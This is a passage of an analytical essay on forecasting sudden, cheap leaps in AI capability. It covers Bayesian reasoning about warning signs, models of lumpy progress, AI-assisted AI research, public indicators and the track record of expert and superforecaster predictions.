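The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code that people's capacity to review it now limits the speed of development. That limit would disappear if Anthropic trusted AI to review the code too, so a change of policy could abruptly raise the speed with no change in the AI.

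Other figures are people's own estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated a productivity gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of about 4 times from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026. People are bad at estimating such gains, and Cunningham and colleagues trust the upward trend more than the numbers. Spending is harder to exaggerate. Willison describes a chart OpenAI published of what its median researcher spends on AI each day, which rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. At $150 an hour for skilled work, $600 would pay for four hours of a person's time, so OpenAI seems to value the help at about half a colleague's work.

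### Who outside can see it

METR has drawn public evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time 33-fold through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to gain each further 1 percent of speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they contributed little.

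This is a hard test because people had already found the easy gains. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that tunes an algorithm to a robot in an orchard, and they mention a common view that such agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If that view is right, an agent's score depends heavily on how many improvements people have left within its reach, and a poor result on an algorithm people have already tuned heavily is weak evidence of how the agent would do on one they have barely tuned.

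Contests of this sort cannot show what happens inside a company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates this with CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, but public benchmarks do not measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Outsiders need evidence from the developers to learn that.

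AI developers choose which data to release. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for their own research, although their calculation depends on it. They also ask for data on the yearly growth of software efficiency, how companies divide research spending among people, chips and data, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Companies could collect some of this easily, for example by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

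The reliability of a developer's published figures depends on how well they are checked. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's view that other developers could produce the same index and have third parties validate it. Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to what its employees have. They would be the first outsiders able to tell whether *r* was rising or a statistic only made it look that way. Eth and Davidson want something similar for the whole industry, because rules based on chip counts would miss an acceleration that happens entirely in software. A developer that declined to take part could go through the whole acceleration without any outsider being able to measure it, while its rivals' figures still showed a loop too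 weak to sustain itself.

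## How forecasters could watch and update

Forecasters outside the AI companies can still follow the two signs of an affordable leap. By Bayes' rule, though, seeing either sign should raise their estimate of the chance of a leap by less than they might hope.

### What the signs are worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an affordable leap within ten years. Suppose also that both signs appear in 90 percent of worlds where such a leap is coming and 60 percent of worlds where it is not. All three figures are invented. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the signs if a leap is coming, divided by the probability of seeing them if it is not. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5.

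It helps to imagine a thousand worlds. A leap is coming in 100 of them, and 90 of those show the signs. No leap is coming in the other 900, but 540 of those show the signs as well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, does the same count:

chance of a leap if the signs appear = 90 ÷ (90 + 540) ≈ 14 percent

chance of a leap if they do not = 10 ÷ (10 + 360) ≈ 3 percent

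Seeing the signs adds about four percentage points. Not seeing them removes almost three quarters of the danger.

The signs are close to a necessary condition for a leap, so their absence is stronger evidence than their presence. Similarly, a clear sky nearly rules out rain, but many cloudy days stay dry. However reliably the signs come before a leap, the likelihood ratio from seeing them cannot be higher than 1 divided by the share of worlds without a leap that also show them. If that share is 60 percent, the limit is about 1.67, and seeing the signs would raise a 10 percent probability of a leap to at most about 16 percent.

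The absence of the two signs is reassuring only about leaps that need them. Suppose there is another 5 percent chance that a big company leaps ahead by having AI do its AI research, and that the two signs are no more common before this kind of leap than in a world with no leap. If the signs are absent, the chance of an affordable leap falls to about 3 percent, but the chance of the company's leap stays at about 5 percent. The total chance of a leap falls from 15 percent to 8, and two thirds of the remaining risk comes from the company's leap, which the signs do not help predict.

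### The decades before 2010

Sixty percent is probably too low an estimate for the share of worlds without a leap that still show the signs. Computing power got cheaper for decades before 2010. If its price halved every two and a half years, close to the rate Epoch AI found for graphics chips in its earlier study, it fell about 65,000-fold between 1970 and 2010. Over the same period, programs mostly failed at creative work, and no world-changing leap followed.

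The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil treated cheap hardware as a sign, expecting human-level AI to follow once ordinary computers matched the brain's computing capacity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes these as "hardware parity" arguments. Later analyses suggest that algorithms, data and training methods matter independently of hardware.

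Others treated impressive demonstrations as a warning sign. Hanson told AI Impacts that excitement about AI had boomed in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, and that each time people mainly pointed to programs that could do something new. In the 1960s, people reasoned that a program that could play chess would be able to do anything.

If something happened in *s* out of *n* cases, a rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a rough estimate of its chance in the next case, (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Counted loosely, both signs were present in all six decades from 1950 to 2010, and none of the six had a leap. The rule therefore puts the chance of seeing both signs in a decade without a leap at 7 ÷ 8, or about 88 percent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.03. With that ratio, seeing the signs raises a 10 percent chance of a leap to 10.3 percent, and not seeing them lowers it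 only to 8 percent. The true figure is uncertain because one long condition ran through all six decades, so they are not separate cases, but signs that are nearly always present give little evidence of a coming leap.

A forecaster can avoid this result by defining the first sign more strictly. Under the rule of $1 million for a human lifetime of learning, the sign was absent throughout the decades before 2010, so those quiet decades no longer count as false alarms. They don't test the strict sign either, because nobody has observed a long period with the sign present. From now on, each year without a leap adds a false alarm and should slightly lower the forecaster's trust in the sign.

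The signs also give little information about timing. A 14 percent chance over ten years is about 1.5 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly, compared with about 1 percent a year before the forecaster saw the signs. In past cases of cheap, sudden advances, the two conditions lasted anywhere from about three years to more than thirteen. A government that learned of these conditions would know that the decade was somewhat more dangerous, but not in which year to act.

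### Lumpy progress and waiting times

Hanson's estimate that powerful AI has a half-percent chance of arriving each year, if it is on average 200 years away, holds only if it arrives in a single lump. He told AI Impacts that less lumpy progress narrows the range of likely dates around the same average, until one can say that AI will take "10% less or 10% more" time than expected. An early surprise is then very unlikely.

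A simple model, which is not Hanson's, puts numbers on this. Suppose that progress needs *k* lumps of equal size, and that each one arrives at random once the one before it is in place. The average wait stays the same, but its spread shrinks:

standard deviation of the wait = average wait ÷ √*k*

With 100 lumps the standard deviation is a tenth of the average, which matches Hanson's 10 percent. The table shows the chance that the last lump arrives within ten years. The right-hand column uses an average wait of 20 years, which is closer to what expert panels now expect.

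| Number of lumps | Average wait of 200 years | Average wait of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 5 | Less than 0.001% | 11% |
| 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

If the average wait between insights is long, almost all the danger in the next ten years comes from the possibility that only one insight is missing. Lumpiness matters less when the wait is short, and even a forecaster who thinks five more insights are necessary should then give an 11 percent chance of a leap within those ten years.

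The model also shows when a sign would be very informative. In the row with two lumps and the 200-year average, suppose the first lump is cheap computing power and the second is the missing insight. Before the first arrives, the chance of a leap within ten years is 0.5 percent. When it arrives, the chance jumps to 9.5 percent and stays there for as long as the insight is missing, so a forecaster who checks the sign again learns nothing new. In reality, the first step was also more predictable than in the model, where it arrives at random. Anyone who extended the price trend in 2015 could have seen roughly when a lifetime of computation would become affordable, so forecasters learned little when it did.

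Hanson added that it helps to know how far along the field is. If research has taken many decades to get halfway, finishing in the next five years is much less likely than it would be if the chance were the same every year. In 2019 he thought experienced researchers were the best judges of this and agreed that AI was not close, though fewer of them would say so now.

### Indicators that separate fast progress from slow

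*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025), lists signs the public could observe, starting from two scenarios. In the slow one, AI keeps improving at tidy problems with clear answers, agents mostly disappoint, and by 2035 AI is about as much a part of daily life as the smartphone. In the fast one, AI speeds up its own development, and a few major breakthroughs let it handle messy work. Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95 percent of economic activity. Even in the fast scenario, he found it hard to imagine AGI arriving before the end of 2028.

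On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Several have since come out on the fast side:

- He wanted another big step in reasoning models during 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, and the research proofs of 2026 went much further.
- He wanted agents that keep a plan together for hours. In May 2026 METR's measurements showed an Anthropic model completing software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with an 80 percent success rate.
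- He wanted people to adopt agents widely. By the spring of 2026, people were using agents so heavily that chips ran short.
- He wanted spending on data centres to keep growing geometrically, and it has.
- He wanted at least one model clearly larger than its contemporaries. Grok 4 probably counts, though a larger training run does not always mean a larger model.

The others are harder to judge because he gave no test for them, so people could still be arguing about whether they had been met when AGI arrived. He wanted AI to do well on work without clear right answers, to resist attempts to trick it, and to spread beyond early adopters. On adoption, Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI's effects were not yet visible in economy-wide statistics. He also wanted one new technique a year as important as reasoning models, preferably one that lets AI keep learning on the job.

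Newman predicted impressive mathematics in both of his scenarios, so the mathematical results have a likelihood ratio near 1 and are weak evidence for the fast path. Evidence that would distinguish the scenarios comes from work that nobody can check automatically. AI agents failed at such work in the last careful test.

Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, and he doubted that outsiders would be able to tell. In the comments, one reader gave a 20 percent chance that by January 2027 AI would make a leading company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. Another expected at most a doubling, because computing power and the judgment of senior researchers limit progress more than engineering hours do. The second reader's forecast looks better so far, since Anthropic did not yet believe in August 2026 that its research was moving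 twice as fast. But Anthropic's statement was about its whole research effort, while the readers were forecasting the productivity of researchers.

The list does little to help forecasters foresee an affordable leap. Nearly every indicator would be met if many companies made fast progress together and no project pulled away. Byrnes's brain-like AI could come from a small laboratory while every indicator pointed to slow progress. The list is more useful for foreseeing a leap by a company that automates its research, because that company would first have to be on the fast path.

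### Questions that forecasters already answer

Public forecasting questions are useful because someone eventually checks the answers. Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has long-running questions about "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for AGI moved from 50 years away in 2020 to less than ten years away by 2025. They add that Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many common definitions.

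The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and members of the public every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round from April and May 2026. One question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

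The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, they put the median date at 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it would happen before 2039. Superforecasters put the median at 2047. Because the question limits running costs, it is closer than most to the idea of an affordable leap. But it doesn't limit training costs, so a system that only the richest company could build would count.

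The institute also asks about a "rapid" scenario for AI, but its early report misinterpreted the answers. The panel had predicted how many of its own members would say that each scenario best matched events, which is not the same as the chance that the scenario comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised its report after a critic explained the error. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* report, another critic pointed out that the panel had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress and could not answer "none of these". A leap that put one project ahead of the whole world would fit none of the three scenarios well.

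The forecasting question closest to the sign of creative failure is about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. If OpenAI's claim about one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, holds up, the question will have resolved within about a year. The spring 2026 survey covered creative thinking, but only in a question about whether AI would make people better or worse at it.

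None of these questions asks whether a small project will overtake large ones, how big the gap between the best and second-best developer will become, or how much computing power a creative system needs. A forecaster interested in affordable leaps would need questions like the following, which are illustrations:

| Question | Measure | Threshold | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a lifetime of learning become very cheap? | Cost of renting chips for 1e24 FLOP at their rated speed | Under $100,000 | End of 2030 | Public rental prices and Epoch AI's chip data |
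| Will a cheaply trained system do creative mathematics? | Problems solved on FrontierMath Erdős by a system trained with under 1e24 FLOP | At least one | End of 2028 | Epoch AI |
| Will AI do creative research? | Share of AI papers that reviewers would accept without knowing who wrote them | At least the human share | End of 2027 | The larger study planned by Kirgis and colleagues |
| Will a small project take the lead? | New top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with under a tenth of the previous leader's training computation | Any such record | End of 2028 | Epoch AI |
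| Will one developer pull away? | Gap between the best and second-best developer on the same index | 14 points | End of 2028 | Epoch AI |

The training limit in the mathematics question has to include any larger model whose output the system learned from. Otherwise a small model that copied Astra would count as a breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that two successive triplings of software efficiency would add about 14 points, the figure used in the last question.

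The question about a small project taking the lead is the most useful of the five, because a yes would be rare unless a leap were coming. DeepSeek's V3 would not have met the condition, and the tiny models that solved ARC puzzles would not have come close. If such an upset happens in half of the worlds where a leap is coming and in 5 percent of the others (these numbers are again invented), the likelihood ratio is 10, and one yes raises the probability of a leap from 10 percent to 53 percent. The price question is less useful because its threshold lies almost exactly on the present trend, so the answer would barely change anyone's view of leaps.

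Forecasters asking the last two questions might see the upset only after the leap, because a secret system would not appear on any index and developers often do not publish how much computation they used.

### How well forecasters have read AI so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four of them were about AI tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

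| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so by Bayes' rule it favors the experts' view of AI by that ratio. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65 to 1. This overstates the evidence because anyone who expects fast progress will score well on all four, so the tests aren't independent.

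The forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove thirty to sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a typical forecaster in either group did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the formula.

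Other forecasts have lagged in the same way. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores. The forecast for the MATH test a year later was 12.7 percent, but the actual score was about 50 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers forecast more accurately in the contest's second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

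Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast in one survey was mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. The survey's typical participant was a young AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

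This improvement did not last for everyone. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that by the next month her predictions about software engineering felt "much too conservative". When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its spring survey on 20 April 2026, the best AI system could do software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success, and the median expert on its panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours.

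Experts who forecast AI test scores mistakenly expected the trend to slow down, and a formula that simply extended it was hard to beat. It would be reasonable to correct for this by moving expert forecasts earlier, especially those of superforecasters, and widening their range to allow for faster progress. But this correction applies only to steady progress. An affordable leap is by definition a break in the trend, so extending the trend would have missed AlexNet, for example.

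Nobody has a record of predicting such breaks in AI. Good judgment about the near future does not seem to help, since the tournament found practically no relation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of the long-term risks. Sarma and colleagues cite a tendency among experts to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts' forecasts and like earlier ones that had already failed. A date of 2050 from an expert panel is therefore weak evidence about when a leap might come, and a sudden change in that date may reflect only the experts' reaction to a striking demonstration.

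### Deciding in advance what to do

A forecast is only useful if somebody acts on it. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was drafted by language models under the direction of human researchers, advise against "trip wires" that trigger a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests that experts had designed to stay difficult, and none of these events changed policy much on its own. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people disagree about what it means when AI crosses them.

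They prefer triggers for reassessment, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that has largely automated more than half of AI research. This advice is sensible for the two signs as well. If a ministry had promised emergency measures when a lifetime of computation fell below $1 million, it would have declared an emergency in about 2024 that would still be in force, whereas a promise to review its plans would have taken only a few weeks of staff time.

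After several false alarms, an organisation may stop taking reviews seriously. Hanson told AI Impacts that the public may likewise learn to dismiss warnings about AI if many people give them long before the danger is acute. One protection is to write down beforehand what each reading would change and how often it would occur if no leap were coming. The table lists indicators that could be used for this.

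| Indicator | What it distinguishes | Who can observe it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a human lifetime of computation | Worlds where a small project could afford a leap from worlds where none could | Anyone who follows chip prices | Every year since about 2024, possibly for decades |
| Cheaply trained systems still fail at creative work | A missing insight from a lack of computing power | Anyone, if developers publish their training computation | Most of the years before 2010, and failures due to poor prompting or tools |
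| A new method matches the best systems with a hundredth of the computation | A new paradigm from gradual improvement | Researchers who read and reproduce papers | Narrow successes, such as the tiny models that solve ARC puzzles |
| The same method then succeeds on unrelated tasks | A general insight from a clever trick | Rival laboratories and independent testers | Separate training for each task, or tasks that are more alike than they look |
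| A small project takes the lead on a broad index | A leap from progress that rich companies share | Epoch AI, if the project releases its system | Training on a larger model's output, or questions leaked into the training data |
| One developer's lead over the next grows quickly | A leap from fast progress by everybody | Epoch AI, with a delay if the best systems stay internal | Companies releasing new models at different times |
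| Share of AI research that AI leads, and the speed of that research | A company pulling away by automating research from ordinary use of tools | Developers, and evaluators working inside them | More code without faster progress |
| Length of software tasks that AI can complete | Newman's fast path from his slow one | METR, with access from developers | Gains that do not extend beyond software |
| Spending on data centres | Continued growth of today's paradigm from a slowdown | Investors and readers of company accounts | A financial bubble |
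| Specialists on one topic stop publishing | A hidden discovery from ordinary research | Other specialists, as Flyorov did with fission | Commercial secrecy, a change of job or a failed project |
| Sudden changes in expert forecasts | New information from old opinions | Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute | Impressive demonstrations, as in earlier AI booms |
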